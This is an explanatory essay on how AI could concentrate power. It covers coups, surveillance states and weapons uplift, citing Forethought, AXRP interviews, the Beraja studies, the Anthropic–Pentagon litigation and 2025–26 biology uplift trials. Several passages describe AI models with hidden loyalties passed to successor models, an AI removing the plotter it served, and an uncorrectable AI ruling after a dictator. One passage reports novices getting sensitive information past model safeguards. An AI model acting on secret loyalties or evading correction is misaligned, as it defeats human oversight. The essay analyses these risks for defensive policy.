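An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while actually serving someone else, as a spy does. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their real goals, though Forethought calls today's versions basic and easy to discover. It is concerned about a time when AI does most of the work of building AI. Few humans would then be in a position to notice tampering, and one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next.

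Davidson thinks it may prove too hard to spread a hidden loyalty through an automated military. The military would use hundreds of different systems, contractors would review the designs, and security staff already look for foreign spies. Secret loyalties are therefore the most speculative part of the argument. A leader with enough political strength could insist on an openly loyal workforce without any technical trick.

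The remaining factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, such as superhuman hacking, weapons design or political strategy. If everyone had these, rivals could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow, partly because fewer companies will be able to afford the largest models. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Access may also narrow inside each company. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI takes over the research, a handful of executives might be the only humans working with the best ones. A chief executive may also be able to demand dangerous capabilities despite a rule that keeps them from ordinary staff.

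Davidson doesn't think a coup needs all three. A president with a loyal robot army wouldn't need a brilliant strategy, because the strategy would be obvious. Exclusive access alone is a weaker basis for a coup. A plotter would probably benefit most from using it to work out how to get loyal systems into the army. Without those systems, the AI would have to design and build a private arsenal before anyone intervened, and Davidson admits this scenario relies on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligence.

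### An order to the tax agency

In Barak's hypothetical example of how AI could undermine a democracy without weapons, the head of the tax agency orders audits of several thousand of the government's political opponents to punish them.

With human staff, many people have to handle the order. An auditor recognises some names from the news and compares notes with a colleague, and one of them refuses, resigns or calls a journalist. Few of them need to be brave for the order to leak. If 200 officials know about it and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^200, or about 2%. A director who understands this will probably never give the order.

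With AI staff, each agent receives one taxpayer's file and an instruction to audit it, and never sees the full list of targets. It doesn't read the news or talk to neighbours, so it may have no way of knowing that someone chose this taxpayer for political reasons. Each audit may be legal, and some will uncover unpaid tax. Using more agents also does little to raise the risk of a leak, because they are copies of one model and if one accepts the order, nearly all of them will.

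AI staff would also let the director do more. Forethought points out that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack the staff. A human agency that audited thousands of opponents would have to neglect other work, and somebody would ask why. An AI agency could audit them and still do its other work.

Victims could notice the abuse by comparing notes, and a journalist might suspect that the government's critics were facing far more audits than its supporters, but proving it would require the agency's records. AI removes the employees who would have witnessed the abuse, so the public depends much more on courts, reporters and inspectors who can demand to see the files. Training the AI to obey the law also doesn't help much, since no single agent has done anything illegal.

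### How a coup differs from an AI takeover

A coup by people using AI and a takeover by AI itself share most of their premises. Both require AI that can outdo the people who might resist, holds positions of real power, and has loyalties outsiders can't verify. Both scenarios also involve a model secretly shaping its successor, to serve its own ends in *AI 2027* and on an executive's orders in Forethought's version.

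In a takeover the AI pursues its own goals, while in a coup it pursues a person's. Daniel Filan, interviewing Davidson for AXRP, raised an awkward consequence for safety research. The field is trying to get AI to do what a person wants, which it calls alignment, and a would-be dictator needs an aligned AI. Davidson replied that the coup doesn't depend on anyone having solved alignment, because the president only has to believe that his robots are loyal. If he is wrong, the coup may still succeed, and the AI may later remove him.

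One objection to this scenario is that anyone who seizes power through AI may lose it to the AI, and a sensible person would foresee that. Filan argued that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives, so even a 1 in 20 chance that the AI had loyalties of its own would make a coup a bad bet for them. Davidson answered that a company already selling the system has accepted that risk, and that adding a secret loyalty might not increase it much. Filan replied that a plotter would also have to push the AI into the army faster than he otherwise would. Davidson agreed that this offered some hope and said he hadn't thought of it before.

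The objection is somewhat convincing for cautious executives, but less so for the people most likely to attempt a coup, who already accept a fair chance of prison or death. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before an AI can carry out its own deception. A team of people and AI systems can rehearse a deception for months, whereas an AI acting alone would have to pass every test on its first attempt. If he is right, there could be a period when people can use AI to take power but the AI can't yet take it from them.

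Davidson told AXRP that, if he had to give a number, he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but he called the figure "very made up". He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about the same level. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a summary of a different interview with him, also gives 10%, but specifies that this is over the next 30 years.

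Davidson considers it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent AI, that few effective checks will constrain their leaders, and that some of those leaders will use AI to increase their own influence. His example is Elon Musk, who he says altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk likes. Davidson is less sure that anyone would attempt an outright seizure of power, or that it would work. He suggested 40% for each, which makes 16%, and treated that as roughly in the range of 10%. He then wondered aloud whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government. Putting both doubtful steps at 20% would give 4%, so his estimate is best read as a sign that he takes coups about as seriously as AI takeover.

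He considers autocracies such as China and Russia more exposed than the United States, because their rulers have already removed most of the checks. He also ranks coups above AI-assisted terrorism, because many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone, though he said he hadn't studied this comparison in depth.

### The dispute over a permanent underclass

Some people in the AI industry expect power to concentrate without a coup. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who reports that they believe ordinary people have only a limited time to build wealth. In this theory, once AI and robots can replace all human labour, everyone will be stuck in their present class, with the rich owning the machines and the rest living on welfare.

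Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this. City Journal, which belongs to a free-market think tank, says flatly that a permanent underclass is not coming.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists questioned whether a developed country could sustain growth above 10% a year, because none ever has. Others expected ageing populations, trade wars and political instability to offset some of the gains. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will transform the economy within a few years, but they have little bearing on who would own the gains. A slow transformation could still end with a few owners and a great many people whose work nobody needs, though it would at least leave time to change the tax system.

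The economists have also become less sure of themselves. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that the economist Alex Imas gave up his scepticism in late 2024, after OpenAI released a model that reasons step by step, and that others followed when AI began to write code well. Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists admitted in July 2026 to flying blind on AI. Taking the threat to jobs seriously is far from predicting a permanent underclass, but the experts' doubts now carry somewhat less weight.

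In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak objects that a permanent underclass isn't tenable as long as democracy survives, because voters in economic pain would force the government to act. He adds that fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things Democratic and Republican voters share. Sun seems to agree that politics will decide the matter, since she calls an underclass "a policy choice".

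Democracy may depend on people's work being valuable. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* summarises Davidson's historical argument that industrial countries needed educated and capable citizens to stay competitive, which favoured democracy, and that AGI could reverse this. Forethought compares the danger to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens become less accountable to them. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might also become less accountable. This isn't inevitable. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. Barak is probably right about what voters would do with their power, but economic dominance could weaken that power.

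### Should the AI refuse, or should someone watch it?

AI could replace people who might refuse to help with a power grab, and one remedy is to build AI that would also refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed in the past. Claude should refuse to take part, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. In less flagrant cases, it should consider whether the person is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power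 would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

Barak, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, shares the aim of preventing concentrated power but thinks that relying on a model's character to do so is "doomed to fail". He values what Edward Snowden revealed about American surveillance, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak secrets. He also argues that a model, especially on a classified network, knows too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. And armed forces will want systems that follow clear rules, so they will press for models that refuse less.

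His point about leaks is less damaging than it looks. Anthropic's absolute rules prohibit Claude from taking part in certain acts but don't require it to stop others, so Claude can always comply by refusing. Declining to fire on a crowd takes much less independence than leaking a file.

The lack of context is a more serious problem, and Anthropic partly concedes it. The absolute rules apply mainly when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is helping with something forbidden, and an agent auditing one taxpayer doesn't know whether it is.

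The document offers limited protection against the company's own leaders, because the company can rewrite it. Company leaders are among the most likely plotters in Forethought's analysis. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as a tool for shaping a model, not a source of legal liability. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* notes that the current version never refers to human rights by name, although the 2023 version cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

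Barak would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI inspector can read every document, so officials can't hide wrongdoing in the sheer volume of paperwork. Its operators can also erase its memory, so a government might show it secrets it would keep from a human inspector. In the tax example, an inspector with the complete list of audits could find the pattern that no individual agent could. Barak notes that the US executive branch has adopted AI much faster than Congress or the courts. He wants strong models to be available to every body that oversees the government, the press and ordinary citizens, though wide access carries its own risks.

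But an inspector needs access to files that the officials under suspicion usually control, and its findings have to reach someone with the power to act on them. The inspector itself might also have a secret loyalty. To address this last problem, Davidson proposes using systems from at least two companies, which could audit each other for hidden loyalties. One company's AI might control a military robot while another's could shut it down. He thinks two independent suppliers would provide much of the protection.

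Oversight therefore looks like the better main defence against erosion, which can consist of thousands of individually lawful acts. Refusal matters more in a coup, where the order is blatant and an inspector's report would arrive too late. Forethought recommends both, along with a rule that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also favours writing limits into government contracts, because a government can't change a contract on its own. OpenAI's contract with the US defence department already bars the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. On Windows on Theory, Barak says the real test of the contract will be the safeguards OpenAI builds, and he concedes that the secrecy of classified work makes abuse much harder to detect.

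On AXRP, Filan suggested to Davidson that AI that always upholds the law also has a drawback. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, which an army of law-abiding machines would presumably have prevented. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He suggested that in a constitutional crisis the AI could act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Human soldiers can decide which side to take when a crisis comes, but Davidson thinks the designers of an automated army have to decide in advance, because the machines will respond in some way, even if only by doing nothing.

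## Surveillance states that cannot be overthrown

A ruler who seizes power with the help of AI still has to keep it. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler lost a war, died without a capable heir or faced crowds that soldiers wouldn't shoot. The fear is that a government able to watch everyone could prevent all of this and rule forever.

A surveillance state routinely monitors most of its population, not only suspects. Such states exist today. Totalitarianism goes further. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, defines it by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. Among totalitarian regimes, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and killed about a quarter of the population, the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

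Stable totalitarianism, meaning totalitarian rule that can survive everything that usually brings down a regime, has never existed. 80,000 Hours describes it as lasting for centuries or millennia, and no totalitarian regime has come close to that.

Mass surveillance, total control and permanent rule don't always go together. Cameras cover London, but the British government doesn't demand obedience in every part of life. The Khmer Rouge achieved total control with hardly any electronics. The spread of surveillance therefore doesn't by itself show that permanent tyranny is near.

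### The cost of reading everyone's messages

States could collect information long before they could read it all. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the US National Security Agency, whose director wanted to "collect it all", gathered far more data than it could analyse. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes. It had spent billions of dollars and could point to one case, an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, repeats a similar point by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that the KGB never had enough people to read daily reports on millions of Soviet citizens. AI reduces the labour needed, because a language model can go through text and facial-recognition software can go through video without a person looking at each item.

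East Germany relied on people to monitor its population. By 1988, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to BStU, the archive that keeps the Stasi's records. In a country of about 16.4 million, that was one full-time employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87.

Even the Stasi could not have read everything. Suppose each inhabitant produces and receives 10,000 words a day, roughly an hour of phone calls and a hundred short messages. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read one person's day and can cover 12 people in an eight-hour shift, or about seven after allowing for weekends and holidays. Reading every inhabitant's words would take about 2.3 million full-time readers, 25 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

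A language model could do the same reading for about $5 per person per year, under the following assumptions. AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a fragment of a word.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Words per person per day | 10,000 |
| Tokens per word | 1.33 |
| Tokens per person per year | 4.9 million |
| Reading, at $1 per million tokens | $4.87 |
| A daily note of 100 tokens for the person's file, at $5 per million tokens | $0.18 |
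| Total per person per year | about $5 |
| Total for 16.4 million people | about $83 million |

The prices are round figures for a small but capable model, and larger models can cost several times as much. Even at ten times these prices, the total would be about $830 million a year, compared with about $91 billion for 2.3 million human readers paid $40,000 each.

The calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, which encryption can make high, and the cost of the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day, it produces 16,400 false alarms. An officer who spends an hour on each can clear eight in a shift, so the state would need about 3,400 officers, less than 4% of the Stasi's full-time staff. A dictatorship might tolerate this error rate even though a fair court would not.

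### Facial recognition and unrest in China

AI surveillance threatens freedom only if it helps a government stay in control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in China. They identified 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between police or other security bodies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

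Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Measuring whether the purchases work is harder, because police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, and a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. The economists therefore used the weather, which police cannot control. Certain weather conditions make unrest more likely in a prefecture when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. These conditions led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by half.

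Cameras without AI had no detectable effect, as one would expect if a shortage of people to review the material had limited surveillance. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference either. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that well-run places both buy more technology and have less unrest.

The main result is not very firm, however. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the reduction from AI alone is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The weather is random but the purchases are not, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the effect. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and reducing local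 unrest is much less than making a government impossible to overthrow.

The study's main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These made up almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined the code of a police app from Xinjiang and found that it marked people as suspicious for things like using unusually large amounts of electricity or avoiding their own front door. The study therefore probably covers Xinjiang, where surveillance is harshest, less completely than other regions.

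### Exports, African cities and American data

Chinese companies also sell surveillance AI abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern among mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies such as robotics.

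Strong democracies bought more, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, although they made slightly fewer deals with China. The data come largely from announcements and news reports, which can miss secret sales and don't show how the buyer uses the system.

Electoral institutions tended to weaken in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance systems during unrest. The economists write in the Taipei Times (2024) that they don't interpret this as an effect of AI. They think a regime that wants more control buys surveillance and weakens elections at the same time. If so, an export ban would take away one of the regime's tools without changing its aims.

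A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, reported by Bencherif, found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, or about $2 per inhabitant. The governments usually say that the systems fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that they do. They also found that cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and people have protested.

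Bencherif argues that such cameras rarely have to lead to an arrest to deter protest, because people who know the state can identify them stay at home. This is plausible, and it would make much of the harm hard to count, because there is no record of protests that never happened.

Ball describes a growing network of licence-plate cameras in the United States, including those of the company Flock, which police can combine with AI to follow a car. In his most alarming example, he imagines agents of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, arriving in another city whose residents oppose them. The government uses legally bought commercial data to identify the organisers of a protest, and AI personas join their private chat groups. By the time people reach the street, facial-recognition systems are ready to pick out particular individuals.

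Ball argues that all the technology in this story is already widely used, and that a government could at least claim that existing law permits it. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that Americans still have their individual rights only through "the good fortune of incompetence". That is too pessimistic about courts and elections, which also limit what agencies do. But the cost calculation supports Ball's main point that a lack of staff no longer offers much protection.

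### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because so much surveillance may be legal, a dispute over the words "any lawful purpose" became important in 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the company refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose and that suppliers could not dictate how.

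On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, one inconsistency she noted was that days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to supply its technology.

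A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling but that the law before it did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

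Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

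Neither ruling settles how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. OpenAI's Pentagon contract contains a similar limit, which suggests that the dispute was partly about who interprets it. The Pentagon reasonably argues that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Yet if AI has replaced the officials who might have objected, the supplier may be one of the few parties still able to refuse. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Congress should protect privacy by law rather than leave the decision to the military or a company. A law would be a firmer safeguard than a contract, at least while Congress and the courts can enforce it.

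### How dictatorships end

If a ruler escaped such limits, people would have to rely on what has brought down dictatorships before. 80,000 Hours names war, resistance and the deaths of leaders. Dictators have also fallen because their generals and officials abandoned them.

Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI could protect a dictatorship from invasion by giving it a lasting military lead, but its rivals are developing AI too. It may not need such a lead, since nuclear weapons already make other countries reluctant to invade.

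The Chinese evidence indicates that AI hinders popular revolt more directly, by helping police find organisers early. But in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany despite the Stasi's informers. The security forces didn't open fire, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Identifying people deters them when they expect punishment, but a state can't easily imprison everyone in a very large crowd, so it has to prevent the crowd from forming or find someone willing to shoot.

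A regime needs soldiers and officials who are willing to shoot. It can use AI to watch its generals as closely as its dissidents, which makes it harder for the generals to plot, and AI could eventually replace many soldiers and officials. In a small sign of this shift, Chinese police departments that had bought facial-recognition AI hired fewer people a year later and put more of the recruits in desk jobs. But even a smaller force can mutiny. To rule out defection, a dictator would need machines that can do nearly all the work of coercion and that nobody else can redirect.

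Succession may be the hardest problem. When Francisco Franco died in 1975 after decades in power, Spain became a democracy within a few years, although he had chosen his successor. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might help dictators invent ways to extend their lives. Or a dictator could give an AI control of the army and the surveillance system and order it to pursue his goals after his death, with error-correction techniques to keep those goals from changing.

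That second solution would require a dictator to trust an AI that nobody could correct once he was dead. If its goals differed even slightly from his, he would have created the loss of control that safety researchers fear. His heirs would also have strong reasons to alter the system while he was dying. AI can already help police find protest organisers, but nobody has shown that an AI can govern faithfully for centuries.

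### Weaknesses that surveillance may not cure

Fear makes a dictator's information worse. People who know that someone is reading their messages stop writing what they think, so the messages reveal less even if they are easy to monitor. Bencherif describes another problem with predictive systems. The software marks someone as a likely organiser, the police warn or detain him, and no protest takes place. Officials then conclude that the prediction was correct, though he may have planned nothing. A system that learns from such cases can become more confident without becoming more accurate. AI may still help a ruler in other ways, for example by comparing a local official's favourable report with payments, traffic and hospital records, which are harder to fake than opinions.

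The people who run the surveillance can also turn on the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee. AI reduces the number of people with access to everyone's secrets but gives each of them more power. A dictator could use a second system to watch the operators of the first, but he would have to trust the people who ran the second.

Evidence from China gives some reason to doubt another hope, that repression will ruin the economy. Dictators can seize successful companies, which discourages people from building them, and a poor country falls behind its rivals. But Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. They also wrote more commercial software and became three times as likely to begin exporting, possibly because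 the contracts gave them money and access to large amounts of police data.

However, the success of this one favoured industry doesn't show that a whole economy can flourish under total control. The economists cite imperial Germany's chemical industry and Soviet aerospace as earlier cases of innovation under undemocratic rule, but both states still collapsed.

Foreign rivals can undermine a surveillance state without invading it. Most East Germans could watch West German television and see how people lived there. Free countries also take in exiles and develop technology that a closed state lacks. For this reason, 80,000 Hours worries especially about a totalitarian world government, which would have no rivals. But it thinks a dictator is more likely to entrench himself in one powerful country, which would still have rivals abroad.

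80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. For that to happen, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate a substantial part of the world and entrench itself. The first step is easy to imagine, since about half of all countries are autocracies. But the organisation gives a dictator who is able to attempt entrenchment only a 5% chance of success. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He fears that governments trying to guard against other catastrophes will build the surveillance such a regime would need.

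The two estimates cover different periods and different kinds of regime, so neither can be used to check the other. The lower one is from 80,000 Hours, which expects a dictator to fail partly because the rest of the world would resist him. If people took the low estimate as a reason not to resist, it would become too low.

### Where the present harm meets the dystopia

Present-day harm and dystopia are hard to separate here. If a woman stays away from an opposition rally because she has seen the cameras on the route, she has lost some of her freedom today, even if her government falls next year. If the government survives because millions of others make the same choice, the cameras have also helped bring about the dystopia. A law that stops police from tracking people without a warrant would therefore address both dangers.

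The two concerns do lead to different priorities elsewhere. People who care only about present-day harm have little reason to study whether a dictator could leave his army to an AI, while those who care only about permanent tyranny might pay little attention to the harm of a wrongful arrest in a country with reliable elections.

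## Weapons in the hands of rogue groups and states

Governments often defend surveillance as protection against terrorists. AI may strengthen their case, because it could help people build weapons they couldn't build alone. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes such misuse from accidents because its main cause is a human decision about how to use the technology.

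The debate centers on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available help, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it in different ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks at whether AI helped an attacker work faster, reach more victims or get deeper into their systems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a stricter standard, counting uplift as real only when AI makes an inexperienced person competent. The choice of measure matters because someone whose chance of success rises from 1% to 2% has doubled it but will still almost certainly fail.

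### What different attackers lack

A lone attacker usually lacks knowledge, materials and money, while an organised group may have money and many helpers but still lack rare expertise. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult was rich and its members included trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to biosecurity experts, AI could lower the barriers for such a group. It also describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had already used AI tools from at least five companies, partly for combat operations and the design of explosive devices.

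A state can pay for scientists and laboratories, so the danger it poses depends on its restraint. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state. Deterrence works only if those countries can tell who attacked. A biodefence commission listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* warns that AI could design biological agents that existing methods can't trace to their makers.

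### An attack as a chain of steps

An attack succeeds only if every step does, and AI helps most with the steps where the attacker lacks knowledge. The probabilities below are invented and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Step | Lone attacker | Lone attacker with AI | State | State with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to attack | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Knows what to do | 2% | 20% | 90% | 99% |
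| Gets the materials | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Does the practical work | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Delivers the weapon before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Completes all five | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.73% | 0.80% |

AI makes this lone attacker ten times more likely to succeed, but that only raises his chance from 0.01% to 0.1%. Even perfect knowledge would only raise it to 0.5%, because the other steps would still usually stop him. The risk also depends on how many people try. With 1,000 such attackers, AI would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 1.

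AI increases the risk of an attack by the state by only about a tenth. A crisis that raised the state's willingness to attack from 1% to 2% would double that risk.

In practice, the steps aren't independent. A person who understands the task better may also waste fewer materials and make fewer practical mistakes, so AI could improve several steps at once. In biology, researchers have tried to measure how much AI improves the practical work.

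### The 2026 laboratory trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a high score on written questions doesn't show that a beginner could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

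Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

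The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial tested only the middle of the process, and an attacker would also have to complete the steps before and after it.

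Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This seemed to support the view that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found another obstacle in the participants' conversations with the models, which had often given wrong advice.

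For one planning step, the original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of them then used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. A lack of practical skill therefore held people back less than the first analysis suggested, although some of those with bad plans might have failed anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

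Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. AI already provides a large uplift on computer-based biology tasks, where practical skill plays no part. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

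Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if such a trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The likelihood of an outbreak would rise much less than the novices' success rate, as one would expect if attackers can also fail at other steps.

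### The thresholds that laboratories set

AI companies can't wait for a trial of every model, so they set their own thresholds. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its policy, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

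Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second. It also treats the later Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections. These classifications don't contradict the trial, which tested mid-2025 models. But a company can treat a model as dangerous when choosing safeguards without having shown that novices can build a weapon with it.

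In June 2026 Anthropic called the judgement about novel weapons much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For its successor Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams work on two demanding research scenarios. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. Yet no team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

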